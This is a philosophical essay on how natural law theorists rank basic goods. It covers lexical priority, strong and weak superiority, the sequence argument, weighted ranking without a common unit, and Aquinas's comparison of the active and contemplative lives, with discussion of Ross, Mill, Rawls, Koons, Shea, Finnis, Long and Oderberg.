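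Newman compares suffering with wrongdoing, and he goes further than Aquinas's remark about grace and the universe. A venial sin does not deprive anyone of grace, so the liar keeps the good that Aquinas ranked above all of nature. But Newman makes the comparison only "so far as temporal affliction goes", which sets aside any harm that famine does to souls. He also says that although the Church would rather save one bandit's soul than build a hundred railway lines across Italy, it values such works insofar as they serve a spiritual good.

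Newman's sentence implies more than the strict but familiar rule that nobody may lie, even to prevent a famine. He says that the famine would be better than the lie, so someone who could prevent either a famine or a stranger's harmless lie, but not both, would have reason to prevent the lie. Mills (2020), in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven*, calls the line notorious and wishes the claim were untrue. The rule against lying is much easier to defend, and Aquinas's remarks about sinning to help a neighbour support only a rule of that kind.

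### Virtue, pleasure and liberty

Philosophers have made similar claims without relying on grace. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) trace them back at least to the eighteenth century, when Francis Hutcheson thought a short exercise of virtue was worth incomparably more than the most lasting sensual pleasure.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave this idea its best-known modern form in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He suggested that virtue and pleasure lie on one scale of value, but that virtue begins above the highest point pleasure can reach. Any amount of virtue would then be better than any amount of pleasure.

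Ross withdrew the suggestion nine years later in *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*. He now thought that if virtue and pleasure were on one scale, pleasure would counterbalance a little virtue once enough people enjoyed it for long enough. He could not believe that it would, so he concluded that the two are good in different senses. He held that virtue is good in itself and deserves admiration, while other people's innocent pleasures are good only in the sense that it is right to take satisfaction in them.

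This change moved the priority from goods to duties. Ross accepted that things good in different senses cannot be compared in goodness, so he could no longer say that virtue was better than pleasure. He could still say that the duty to promote virtue always comes before the duty to give others pleasure. This rule is fairly attractive when the pleasure is a treat, but much less so when the alternative to promoting virtue is relieving severe pain, which Ross groups with giving pleasure elsewhere in the chapter.

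John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". Many readers take this to mean that the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any finite amount of a lower one. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, argues that the passage does not require this reading, because Mill mentions only quantities that someone could experience.

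If a great poem were worth a million hours of sunbathing, nobody who lived for eighty years, or about 700,000 hours, could get enough sun to make up for missing it. Someone who lived for two hundred years could, whereas under lexical priority no length of life would be enough. Mill's judges would give the same answer whether they ranked the poem lexically first or just gave it a very large weight.

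Mill's claim is also ambiguous about whether the higher pleasures contain more pleasure or are only worth more. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that they may contain more pleasure than any number of lower ones. On that reading, more pleasure is always better, as utilitarians traditionally hold. On the other reading, the lower pleasures may add up to more pleasure and still be worth less, which is harder to reconcile with what Mill called the Greatest Happiness Principle.

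Rawls puts principles of justice, not goods, in lexical order. In section 8 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says people must satisfy the first principle before they turn to the second, and the second before the third. His main example is the priority of liberty. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* quotes his rule that a society may restrict basic liberties "only for the sake of liberty". Greater wealth is not a sufficient reason to restrict them. A less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberties, and people with less than equal liberty must be able to accept the inequality.

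Rawls's rule applies to institutions, so it does not imply that liberty is lexically above wealth in a person's life. Rawls also requires the earlier principles to make limited demands that people can meet, since otherwise the later ones would never apply. A society can establish equal basic liberties and then turn to the economy, but a person who put knowledge lexically above health would never turn to health, because there is always more to learn.

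### Strong and weak superiority

In 1986 the philosopher James Griffin distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse, which he called trumping and discontinuity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call them strong and weak superiority and define them for items that people can have in any number:

- An item A is strongly superior to an item B if one A is better than any number of Bs.
- A is weakly superior to B if there is some number of As that is better than any number of Bs.

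Most ordinary goods are not superior to one another in either sense. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. That person would probably choose Copenhagen instead if enough days were added to the holiday there.

Griffin's own example makes weak superiority attractive. He thought fifty years of very high well-being, with close relationships, understanding, beauty and some accomplishment, are better than any number of years barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly preferred a century of ecstasy to an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. Neither example implies that a single day at the high level would be better than an endless life at the low one.

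Lexical priority asks for more than strong superiority, because it covers every trade-off, including small ones in a life that already has plenty of both goods. The weighted formula from the earlier example of study and exercise can show the difference, with a cap on what health contributes:

V = 3√K + H/(H + 1).

The last term grows with health but never reaches 1. One unit of knowledge alone scores 3, so it beats any amount of health alone. But a person with ten units of knowledge and no health scores about 9.49, and exchanging one unit of knowledge for one of health raises the score to 9.5. No amount of health would make up for giving up two of the ten units. A unit of knowledge is therefore strongly superior to a unit of health, but knowledge does not have lexical priority.

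### The sequence argument

The best-known objection to strong superiority uses a series of goods, each only slightly worse than the one before. Suppose hearing a great symphony is strongly superior to hearing an advertising jingle. A critic can place other pieces of music between them to form such a series. It seems that enough hearings of each piece would make up for one hearing of the piece before it. If ten are always enough and the jingle is four steps below the symphony, then 10,000 hearings of the jingle are worth one of the symphony.

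To avoid this conclusion, the defender has to find a step at which one hearing of a piece is better than any number of hearings of the next, although the two pieces are almost equally good. Such a break seems arbitrary wherever it falls.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that there must be such a break if three conditions hold:

1. Any two options are comparable.
2. "At least as good as" is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
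3. Replacing one part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

They call the third condition weak independence. It lets the critic replace one hearing of the symphony with ten of the second piece, then each of those ten with ten of the third, and so on down to the jingle.

A defender can reject this condition. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three kinds of item, in which each additional item of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before it.

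| Kind | Value of one | Value of two | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One item of the first kind is worth 5, and items of the third kind can never be worth more than 4 together, so the first kind is strongly superior to the third. But no kind is strongly superior to the next. Three items of the second kind are worth 5.25, which is more than one of the first, and two of the third kind are worth as much as one of the second. Six items of the third kind are worth only about 3.9, because each adds less when there are already others of its kind. The critic would therefore be wrong to infer from these comparisons that six items of the third kind are worth more than one of the first.

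This also shows that Ross gave up his first view too quickly. He assumed that if pleasure and virtue were on one scale, enough pleasure would have to counterbalance a little virtue. That does not follow if the total value of pleasure approaches a limit and even the smallest amount of virtue is worth more than that limit.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses the same result to defend lexical views about harms. Its argument is a good answer to the claim that all such views require a sharp break, but it does not work for strict lexical priority, because that view also covers small gains.

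The reply is also more plausible for some goods than for others. The thousandth hearing of a jingle may well add less to a person's life than the first, but it is much harder to believe that the millionth person to starve matters less because so many others are starving. Anyone who defended Newman's comparison this way would have to say that, beyond some point, further deaths make a famine almost no worse.

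Even without weak independence, the sequence must contain a milder break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in a sequence is weakly superior to the last, some item must be weakly superior to the next. In the table, for example, two items of the first kind are worth 7.5, more than any number of the second. One can either conclude that no good in such a sequence is superior to another or accept that weak superiority can hold between goods that differ only slightly in value.

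Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the right response to the sequence argument may depend on the goods being compared. They find it hard to believe that enough moments of one pleasure could be better than any number of moments of a slightly less intense one, but they are less troubled by superiority in theories that list several objective goods. Natural law theories list several such goods, so the argument may have less force against them than against Mill.

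If weak independence holds, moving from strong to weak superiority does not avoid the problem either, as Cato (2026) shows in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*. Suppose that A is only weakly superior to B, so that some number of Bs, say 100, is at least as good as one A. Weak independence lets us replace As one at a time, so 200 Bs are at least as good as two As, 300 are at least as good as three, and so on. Then no number of As is better than every number of Bs, which contradicts A's weak superiority.

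New natural law theorists would reject the first condition, because they deny that all options are comparable. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar result without that condition: somewhere in the sequence there must be neighbours such that some number of the first is not worse than any number of the second.

### Whether grace and knowledge escape the argument

A Catholic defender can accept the proof and place the break between nature and grace. The sequence argument is troubling because neighbouring goods in the sequence are so alike. But if nature and grace differ in kind and nothing lies between them, the break separates two very different goods and is not arbitrary.

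Aquinas's account of grace supports this reply. He considers the objection that people must receive grace gradually, because they can have more or less of it. He answers that something can have degrees and still arrive all at once, as light does when it fills the air. On his view, then, the smallest change that matters here is from having no grace to having some, and nobody is ever halfway between the two.

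For people who believe in grace, this reply explains why one person's grace could outrank the natural good of the universe. But strict lexical priority also requires that a slight increase in someone's existing grace outrank that good, and the reply does not show this.

The reply is weaker for sins. Stealing a farthing is venial and stealing a fortune may be mortal, but a critic can raise the sum one farthing at a time. At some point, it seems, a single farthing would have to make the difference between temporary and eternal punishment. Aquinas would answer that mortal and venial sins differ in kind because of what the person wills, not because of the sum stolen. He thinks acts of will are instantaneous, which makes a sharp line possible in principle, but people often seem to drift into serious wrongdoing without any clear moment of consent.

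A lexical ranking of knowledge and health is harder still to defend. Both belong to the order of nature, so Aquinas's comparison of grace with nature doesn't support it. There also seem to be steps between them, since a good memory, the ability to concentrate and a clear head all belong to a healthy life and are close to the exercise of reason. A Thomist could answer that the intellect is an immaterial power, so no state of the body, however helpful, is itself an act of understanding.

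Even if that is right, knowledge comes in very small pieces, and under lexical priority, learning one more telephone number would be worth more to someone than a lifetime of health, as long as losing their health did not deprive them of other knowledge. A difference in kind between mind and body does not make this easier to accept. Ross did not think all knowledge outranked pleasure, let alone health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross*, he held that knowledge is better than pleasure only when it partly fulfils a desire for knowledge, a desire he considered virtuous.

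Weak superiority is a more promising claim about these goods. A life with plenty of understanding may be better than any length of healthy life with none. A defender can reject weak independence with some plausibility, because another year of health may add less to a life that already has a thousand healthy years. But the claim concerns large amounts of understanding, so it doesn't justify ruining one's health for a little more.

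## Weighted ranking: higher goods count for more but can be outweighed

Shea thinks life and health are more essential to human flourishing than the appreciation of beauty. He also thinks an artist gains less from going for a run than from finishing the greatest painting of her life. Anyone who accepts both views believes that a higher good counts for more but can be outweighed by enough of a lower good.

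Someone who put health lexically first could not agree that the artist should skip a run to keep painting, since even one run adds a little health. Subordination doesn't explain the case well either, because she isn't painting in order to get fit. Weighted ranking does, because the painting adds a great deal to her life and one run would add very little to her health. If she had appendicitis, much more health would be at stake, and she should leave the painting and go to a hospital.

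Many everyday choices involve this kind of weighing. Koons observes that the tenth hour of play in a day is worth much less than the first hour of work, and the tenth hour of work much less than the first hour of play. People who care about several goods therefore have reason to give up some of a higher good when they have plenty of it and are short of a lower one. They can also choose between two goods when neither is a means to the other.

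### One scale or none

Philosophers who accept these judgments may still disagree about how people reach them. Some put every good on a single numerical scale. Utilitarians have traditionally used pleasure or well-being as the scale, and cost-benefit analysts usually use money, estimating what people would pay for clean air or a lower risk of death. The formula V = 3√K + √H, from the earlier example of study and exercise, also puts both goods on a single scale. Others think people weigh goods case by case, without any common unit.

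The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the philosopher Henry Richardson's related distinction between "strong" and "weak" commensurability. Under strong commensurability, one common value ranks the options in every conflict. Under weak commensurability, some value ranks the options in each conflict, but that value can differ between conflicts. Case-by-case weighing doesn't require a single common value, and its defenders can add that the options in some conflicts can't be ranked.

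A numerical scale has the advantage of settling every choice, including choices between gambles, and keeping those choices consistent. Natural law theorists of both camps still reject it because they hold that the basic goods are incommensurable. Finnis calls the instruction to maximize net good "senseless".

Koons and the new natural law theorists disagree about whether goods can be weighed without a common unit. Koons defends what he calls limited comparability, the view that some options are incomparable but many others can be ranked, even when they offer different goods. New natural law theorists deny that any of the basic goods can be compared in this way, so he needs only a few clear counterexamples, and they have to explain away every one.

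### Koons on comparing without measuring

Koons first distinguishes ordinal from cardinal rankings. An ordinal ranking shows which of two options is better, and a cardinal ranking also shows how large the differences between options are relative to one another.

The size of the gaps between goods matters when people take risks. Suppose someone with a damaged knee can live with a limp or have an operation that will either cure the knee or result in the loss of the leg. An ordinal ranking puts the cure first, the limp second and the loss of the leg third, but that order doesn't settle whether to operate. If both results are equally likely, the patient only needs to know which gap is larger, the one between the cure and the limp or the one between the limp and the loss of the leg. If the chance of a cure is only one in three, the patient needs to know whether the first gap is more than twice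 the second, which requires a cardinal measure.

Koons mentions ranking the gaps between options as an intermediate possibility. This gives more information than ranking the options alone, but it needs no unit of value.

Koons also distinguishes comparing goods in the abstract, such as friendship and beauty, from comparing concrete options, such as a walk with this friend today and a concert. He defines several kinds of abstract comparison. In the most demanding kind, whenever two options differ only in how much of goods A and B they offer, the rational choice is the one with more of A. This amounts to lexical priority, and Koons thinks harmony with God's will has it over every other value. A more modest kind compares a particular amount of A with a particular amount of B. A weighted ranking needs this kind, because a larger amount of B might still outweigh that amount of A.

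Koons takes from the philosopher G. E. Moore the idea that the value of a concrete option can depend on how the goods in it combine. One option may therefore be better than another even if the conflicting goods cannot be ranked in the abstract. Koons objects that many new natural law arguments show at most that abstract goods are incomparable, although the theory requires concrete options to be incomparable too.

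Koons then offers two accounts of what could make one good better than another. The first is relative perfection. New natural law theorists accept that some instances of a good are nearly perfect and others barely count as instances. Koons infers that a nearly perfect instance of one good is better than a marginal instance of another, other things being equal. He imagines one person who does only what they excel at, another who excels at some things and does others badly, and a third who deliberately avoids everything they could excel at. The first two lives may be incomparable, but both are clearly better than the third.

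Koons explains this by saying that excellence in one activity "virtually" contains mediocrity in others of the same level, so an excellent painter already has something like the good of a mediocre singer. The comparison is more convincing than the explanation, because a brilliant scholar without friends doesn't have even a mediocre friendship.

Koons's other account ranks goods by level of being. He considers it plausible that reality is ordered, with a share in God's life at the top, followed by the natural life of the intellect, the life of the senses and the life of plants. On this view, scientific knowledge is better than the use of the senses because it belongs to the life of the intellect, and the vision of God is better still. This ranks goods objectively without a common unit, but it depends on accepting that reality has such levels and that a good takes its rank from its level.

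Both accounts still require judgment. For Koons, prudence is mainly the ability to see which concrete goods are weightier. Courageous people know when a risk is worth taking, moderate people know when to fast for the sake of something higher, and beneficent people know whose needs are most pressing. He denies that rules could ever capture all of this knowledge.

Courage is the hardest of these to fit into Koons's account. Deciding whether a risk is worth taking is like deciding whether to have the knee operation, and by his own argument an ordinal ranking of outcomes often can't settle such decisions. Either prudent people have some sense of how much better one outcome is than another, or they compare the risky options directly, without deriving their judgment from a ranking of outcomes.

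### Need and kinship in Aquinas

Koons cites Aquinas as saying that beneficence should lead people to relieve their neighbours' extreme needs before their moderate ones. The passage, in New Advent's *Question 31. Beneficence*, is less general. Aquinas's main rule is that people should do the most good to those closest to them, giving each person the kind of help that suits the relationship. Relatives come first in natural matters, for instance, and fellow citizens in civic ones. But he allows that in certain cases people should help a stranger in extreme need before their father, if the father's need is less urgent.

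In his replies to objections, Aquinas says that if one person is closer and another needier, no general rule can decide between them, because closeness and need both come in degrees, and "the matter requires the judgment of a prudent man". He says much the same about debts. People should normally repay what they owe before giving to relatives, unless a relative's need is urgent enough to come first. If the creditor is in equal distress, a prudent person has to weigh the other circumstances.

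Aquinas weighs closeness against need here without a common unit, since either can prevail and he offers no formula. But these are reasons for helping one person before another, so the passage doesn't show that he would weigh knowledge against health in the same way.

Aquinas compares higher and lower goods in the next question, *The Works of Mercy (Almsgiving)*. He holds that, absolutely speaking, spiritual works of mercy, such as teaching, are better than bodily ones, such as feeding people, partly because the spirit is nobler than the body. But someone dying of hunger needs food before instruction. Aquinas compares this with Aristotle's remark that a needy man does better to make money than to philosophize, although philosophy is the better activity.

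This example doesn't clearly show a lower good outweighing a higher one, because even a teacher who cared only about the starving man's education would feed him so that he lived to learn more. Aquinas also says in the same question that spiritual goods "infinitely exceed" bodily ones, which would be odd if he thought that enough food could outweigh instruction. The example would be better evidence for weighted ranking if the man were hungry but in no danger.

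### Shea's two arguments

Shea first argues that people compare basic goods all the time and that some of their judgments are clearly correct. In one of his cases, a villain will free a captive only after inflicting one of two injuries, and the captive may choose which. One would destroy the ability to form memories, use language or relate to other people. The other would take away sight or the ability to walk. Shea expects most people to choose the bodily injury because they see that psychological flourishing matters more.

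The case is less decisive than it looks, because a severe brain injury would make it hard to pursue almost any good, including friendship, work and religion. New natural law theorists could therefore explain the choice by pointing out that the other goods depend on a working brain, just as they explain a sick person's choice of a hospital over dinner with a friend by pointing out that other goods depend on health.

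The second argument concerns conflicts of duty. In Shea's example, he has promised to help a friend move house, but on the way he learns that his son is badly injured and needs to go to a hospital. He should break the promise. Shea thinks the best explanation includes the fact that his son's life and health are worth more than the goods at stake in the move, though a person's intentions, relationships and circumstances also affect what they should do.

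Shea holds only that basic goods are comparable in some cases, other things being equal, and he denies that any good takes precedence in all circumstances. He suggests that friendship, knowledge, religion and life rank above play and beauty, but adds that comparability doesn't depend on any such hierarchy. So his arguments could succeed without establishing a weighted ranking, although they would remove the main new natural law objection to one.

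### Norms, feelings and commitments

New natural law theorists accept most of Shea's verdicts but explain them without ranking the goods. The legal philosopher R. George Wright had asked how someone who thinks basic values are incommensurable can say that a golfer should give up an hour's play to save a drowning child. George (1992) replies that the choice has a right answer because a moral norm settles it, namely the Golden Rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated.

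Shea responds by changing what the child needs. Suppose the child is swimming happily and wants the golfer to join in to make it more fun. The Golden Rule then no longer requires the golfer to stop playing. The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the child stands to lose, and that seems to involve comparing the child's good with the golfer's.

Finnis partly concedes this. He says that to apply the Golden Rule, people must know which burdens they would consider too great to accept, but he thinks they know this through their feelings because reason can't make the comparison. Koons objects that feelings give people a reason to act only as evidence that something is good for them. He adds that feelings conflict, since the option that attracts someone most now may not be the one they will enjoy most or regret least.

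Unusual feelings also pose a problem. A golfer so devoted to the game that he would sincerely accept being left to drown could apply the rule and play on while someone else drowns. Finnis would surely call that golfer unreasonable. But if we can tell by reason that his feelings are out of proportion to what is at stake, it seems we can make the comparison by reason after all.

Another reply is that morality sets some priorities before anyone chooses a way of life. Shea reports that Grisez, Boyle and Finnis give the example of children, who should put obedience to their parents' legitimate commands above any other interest because they depend on their families to survive. Shea answers that such priorities cover only a few of the comparisons people make. He also thinks they need explaining, and that a theory that bases morality on human goods should explain them in terms of those goods. He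 adds that many of his examples are about what makes a life go better, not about what is right or wrong.

The most plausible new natural law reply appeals to personal commitments, such as a scholar's decision to put truth first. Finnis says people can have good reasons for such a decision, but that these reasons concern their temperament, upbringing and opportunities. Shea accepts this explanation for scholars and for monks who have taken a vow of silence, but argues that it doesn't work for infants. Parents rightly care more about a baby's physical and mental development than about its aesthetic experience, even though the baby has no plan of life.

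People also criticize one another's commitments. One of Shea's examples is a fitness enthusiast who devotes all her spare time to diet and exercise and neglects any serious intellectual activity. She needn't be wronging anyone, and her health doesn't depend on her learning more. Finnis could still appeal to practical reasonableness, which forbids the arbitrary neglect of any basic good. Koons thinks this makes the theory inconsistent, because requiring a balanced life means ranking one package of goods above another as better overall, which is a comparison of value.

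Koons also argues that commitments can't play the role that Finnis gives them. Finnis allows people to change their priorities, so the scholar can always drop the commitment to truth when it becomes inconvenient. Even if the scholar values consistency, consistency is just one more good that can't be compared with the rest.

This objection is too strong. Some activities are worth much less to people who keep abandoning them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing careers. After ten years of practice, a clarinettist has a reason to keep playing that a beginner lacks, even though both are free to change careers. Commitments can affect which option is better for someone, but they don't explain why a person with no relevant commitment should make up with a former best friend before reading the day's news.

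### Whether weighing without a unit is a structure

If no formula governs the weighing and the final decision is left to prudence, "weighing" may be only another name for deciding. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017) describes two situations in which people can compare options without a common unit. In the first, one value is clearly more important than the other. For example, a society with basic liberties and sufficient wealth is better than a richer one without those liberties. In the second, one of the differences is trivial. For example, a society with much more liberty than its neighbour and only slightly less equality is better, other things being equal.

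Outside those situations, Boot thinks, reason often can't assign definite weights. In his main example, a health service can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half have a serious form of a disease and would each gain the equivalent of one extra year in good health from treatment. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two such years. The first group has the greater need, but the second would benefit more. Boot denies that either policy is better or that they are even roughly equal, so he concludes that no impartial argument can fully justify the choice. Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, calls this a range of reasonableness, within which either decision is reasonable but also in a sense arbitrary.

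Boot's example of liberty and equality shows that weighing must account for the size of the differences. A rule that considered only which option had more of each good would treat a large gain in liberty like a tiny one. Koons generalises this point by applying the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to values, treating each good as a voter that favours whichever option contains more of it. Suppose a rule uses only those votes, ranks every set of three or more options completely and consistently, whatever mixture of a finite number of goods they contain, and prefers any option that is better in every respect. Arrow's theorem implies that one good then decides every choice between options that differ in it.

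Such a rule has to put one good lexically first. Koons can avoid this result because he doesn't think all options are comparable and because he lets the size of differences count, even if people can only rank the differences and not measure them.

Weighing goods without a common unit of value also produces a different pattern of choices from a numerical formula. Suppose someone would give up one unit of knowledge for five units of health but not for one, and can't say whether three would be enough. These units measure the amount of each good, as hours or test scores might, and not its value. If five units of health are enough, six must be too, as long as more health is always better. But raising the offer from three units to three and a tenth may still leave the person unsure. Under a formula such as V = 3√K + √H, there is an exact amount of health at which the person is indifferent, and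 any increase beyond it, however small, decides the choice.

Joseph Raz gives a well-known example of the same pattern, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Some philosophers reply that one career may be better, or the two equal, and that our concepts are too vague to say which. On either view, the person can't find the answer by adding up weights.

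Weighing goods without a common unit constrains people only loosely. They must be consistent and can't give any good lexical priority, but they judge for themselves where one good begins to outweigh another.

It also doesn't imply that any good is higher, since people could weigh knowledge against health in every case without thinking that knowledge generally counts for more. Koons's two accounts together suggest that the general claim might mean that when instances of two goods are equally close to perfection, the one from the higher level is better. An excellent understanding of biology would then be better than excellent eyesight. This doesn't settle how knowing a telephone number compares with having good eyesight. Koons's principle that a nearly perfect instance of one good beats a marginal instance of another favours the eyesight, but his explanation of it covers only goods of the same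 level. He therefore has to rely on the judgment of prudent people, who would rather keep their sight than know the number.

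## Which structure traditional Thomists defend

Traditional Thomists take their hierarchy of goods from Aquinas. The three structures differ most clearly over his comparison of the contemplative and active lives. The contemplative life centres on knowing God and the truth, and the active life on practical work, including care of other people. In New Advent's *Question 182. The active life in comparison with the contemplative life*, Aquinas says that the contemplative life is better without qualification, but that people should prefer the active life in some cases.

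### A better life that people should sometimes leave

Aquinas borrows eight arguments for the contemplative life from Aristotle, including that it exercises the intellect, the best part of a human being, and that it requires few external goods. He also says, in the language of subordination, that people love the contemplative life more for its own sake, whereas the active life "is directed to something else". But he then allows that the active life can be preferable because of "the needs of the present life". He supports this exception with Aristotle's remark about philosophy and money, which he also uses in discussing feeding the hungry.

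The exception can't be rare, because meeting needs is the ordinary work of the active life. In *Of The Division Of Life Into Active And Contemplative*, Aquinas says that the active life includes everything people reasonably do to meet the requirements of this life.

In the Latin text on isidore.co, Aquinas calls the contemplative life *simpliciter melior* (simply better), but says that in a case of need the active life is *magis eligenda* (more to be chosen). So for Aquinas, the better life is not always the one to choose.

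Aristotle makes the same distinction in *Topics*. He says that being a philosopher is better than making money, but not "more desirable for a man who lacks the necessities of life". He thinks that, roughly, necessities are more desirable and superfluities are better. By superfluities he means the noble things that people pursue once they have enough to live on, so even a good life counts as a superfluity. The version that Aquinas quotes blurs the distinction because it uses "better" twice. In Bible Hub's *Question of the Comparison Between the Active and the Contemplative Life*, it reads "to become rich is better for one who suffers need".

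All three structures can explain why a poor philosopher should take time away from philosophy to earn a living. Under subordination, money is for the sake of philosophy, so someone who can't philosophize without money should earn some. Under a weighted ranking, a little money can matter more to a destitute person than another hour of thought. Even someone who puts philosophy lexically first has a reason to work. Suppose that without an income this person could philosophize for twelve hours a day but would starve after thirty days, for a total of 360 hours. A job that left two hours a day for philosophy would allow about 21,900 hours over thirty years, so this person would take the job for the sake of philosophy.

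The structures lead to different choices about wealth that nobody needs. Suppose someone has nine units of contemplation and one of wealth, and can give up five units of contemplation for sixteen of wealth. Under the earlier formula, with contemplation in place of knowledge and wealth in place of health, the trade raises the score from 10 to about 10.1, so the weighted ranker accepts. The lexical ranker refuses, and so does anyone who wants wealth only for the sake of contemplation and already has enough. Aristotle and Aquinas make an exception for need, but neither extends it to wealth beyond need.

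A weighted ranker could match their advice by giving wealth almost no value beyond what people need. But the advice would then depend mostly on where one draws the line between need and luxury. Aristotle's remark suggests a different rule, that people should first secure a limited amount of the lower good and then turn to the higher. Rawls orders his principles of justice in a similar way, with the earlier ones making limited demands, but here the less noble good comes first.

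### Whether a lexical reading survives

A person who leaves contemplation to meet other people's needs is a harder case for a lexical reading. Aquinas considers the objection that nobody should leave a greater thing for a lesser one, yet the Church takes people away from contemplation to make them prelates, such as bishops. He answers with Augustine's advice that we should devote ourselves to the truth unless somebody imposes such a burden on us, in which case charity demands that we accept it, but without giving up contemplation altogether. Aquinas concludes that the new bishop's change of life happens "by way not of subtraction but of addition".

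Aquinas must mean by "addition" that the bishop keeps contemplation in his life while taking on other work. Two articles later, he says that nobody can be busy with external works and contemplate God at the same time, so the bishop must lose hours of contemplation. This rules out a reading that a defender of lexical priority could offer, on which the bishop loses no contemplation.

The defender could reply that those hours improve later contemplation. Aquinas says the active life calms the passions that disturb contemplation. He thinks people with a gift for contemplation can become better at it by taking on active work, much as exercise made study more productive in the earlier example. This is a good reason for a beginner to practise the moral virtues. But Aquinas gives a different reason for accepting a bishop's duties, which is that other people need help and charity requires it.

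The defender might also count other people's contemplation. A bishop who teaches a thousand people to pray may increase the total even if he prays less himself. Aquinas partly supports this reply by saying that nothing people offer God pleases him more than applying their own souls and the souls of others to contemplation. But the reply accounts for teaching better than for nursing someone who will die within the week.

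The best reply is that charity, which includes love of neighbour for God's sake, is the higher good. Aquinas says charity is the root of merit. Someone who gives up the sweetness of contemplation for a time, so that God's will may be done, can therefore merit more than someone who keeps contemplating. His example is Saint Paul, who said he would accept separation from Christ for the sake of his brethren.

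This makes the bishop's choice consistent with a lexical ranking, but one that puts the love of God above both contemplation and practical work, and people can express that love through either. A lexical ranking of contemplation over all active goods would let people leave contemplation only when doing so produced at least as much contemplation in the end, and Aquinas sets no such condition.

Subordination fits the whole question better. Aquinas says that the contemplative life comes first by nature and directs the active life, but that the active life comes first in a person's development because it prepares for contemplation. One objection, which uses bridle-making as an example, is that a higher art commands a lower one, so the active life seems higher because Moses gave orders to people who wanted to see God. Aquinas replies that the active life only prescribes works that prepare people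 for contemplation, so it "serves rather than commands". In *Of The Active Life*, he says that the moral virtues belong to the contemplative life when someone practises them for the sake of the quiet of contemplation.

But the order between the two lives doesn't determine how serious a need must be before someone should leave contemplation, or how long they should leave it. Nor does it require everyone to live the same way. Aquinas quotes Gregory the Great, the sixth-century pope, on people so restless that leisure worsens their inner turmoil. Aquinas thinks they are better suited to active work and can prepare for contemplation through it.

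### Long and the order of ends

In Thomistica's *"Goods" Without Normative Order to the Good Life, Happiness, or God*, the American Thomist Steven Long criticizes the new natural law theory for leaving the basic goods unordered before people choose among them. Long argues that whatever contributes neither to a good life nor to happiness with God "is not a good". If the basic goods are goods, they must already be ordered, some closer to the ultimate end than others.

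Long's view is a form of subordination in which the lower goods are subordinate ends. He says that "we desire life in itself, but not merely for itself", since people also want life for the sake of truth, justice and communion with God. He also thinks play can serve the honouring of God, but not the reverse.

Long's argument does not yet establish a hierarchy of goods. Finnis agrees that each basic good contributes to a fully satisfactory life. Several goods can contribute to such a life without one being for the sake of another, as the instruments in a quartet all contribute to a performance. To get a ranking, Long also needs his claim that nobler goods are by nature easier to share.

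Goyette (2013), in *On the Transcendence of the Political Common Good*, explains what this kind of sharing involves. When an army wins, every soldier enjoys the same victory and nobody's share reduces anyone else's, whereas each glass poured from a shared bottle of wine leaves less for the others. Truth is also a common good in this sense, since any number of people can know it, but health is not, because each person seeks the health of a different body.

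This gives Long a reason to rank truth above health without measuring either, but the ranking doesn't determine how much health to risk for a little more truth. He rejects any "Benthamite calculus", the utilitarian method of adding up goods, and says that people must also judge the circumstances before they act.

In his discussion of the death penalty, Long thinks a government may put a murderer to death for the good of society, because the murderer's life ranks below that good. But he also says that nobody may deliberately kill the innocent. So he doesn't rely only on ranking the common good lexically above life, which would let a government kill an innocent person whenever this made society slightly better off.

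Long asks his opponents how much of each basic good people must pursue, and in what order, if they must give every one some place in their lives. He thinks any required minimum implies a standard that exists before anyone chooses. It's a fair question, but he doesn't supply the proportions either, beyond saying that the matter can't be merely quantitative.

### Oderberg's supreme good and urgent needs

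In *The structure and content of the good* (2004), David Oderberg gives the fullest account of how a hierarchy of goods could guide particular choices. He holds that religion is the supreme good but describes it as *primus inter pares*, first among equals.

Some of Oderberg's comparisons sound lexical, but they show at most that religion is strongly superior to friendship. He would rather die without friends than without knowing whether God exists, and he thinks it better to die friendless than never to have worshipped God. These cases compare having none of one good with having none of the other, whereas lexical priority would make even a single extra prayer worth more than a lifelong friend.

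Oderberg's other examples rule that out. A house painter who can paint either a church or a barn should choose the church, other things being equal. But if the painter's family is starving and only the barn pays enough to buy bread, the painter should choose the barn. Oderberg also allows people, in ordinary circumstances, to hurry to the shops instead of to church. He gives religion strict priority only when duties conflict and nothing excuses the person from the religious one.

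He also accepts subordination. He thinks people never go wrong by treating the other basic goods as means to religion, as long as they don't treat them as mere means. He finds something unbalanced in a person who regards every game of Monopoly as a hymn, but he admires someone who, if asked, could explain how the game fits with their ultimate end, or at least doesn't interfere with it.

Apart from religion, Oderberg considers the basic goods equally important, because human beings flourish only when they develop every part of their rational nature. So although he belongs to the traditional camp, he doesn't rank knowledge above health in general. He compares goods in particular situations instead, using principles such as these:

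- Merely useful goods give way to necessary ones.
- Less urgent needs give way to more urgent ones.

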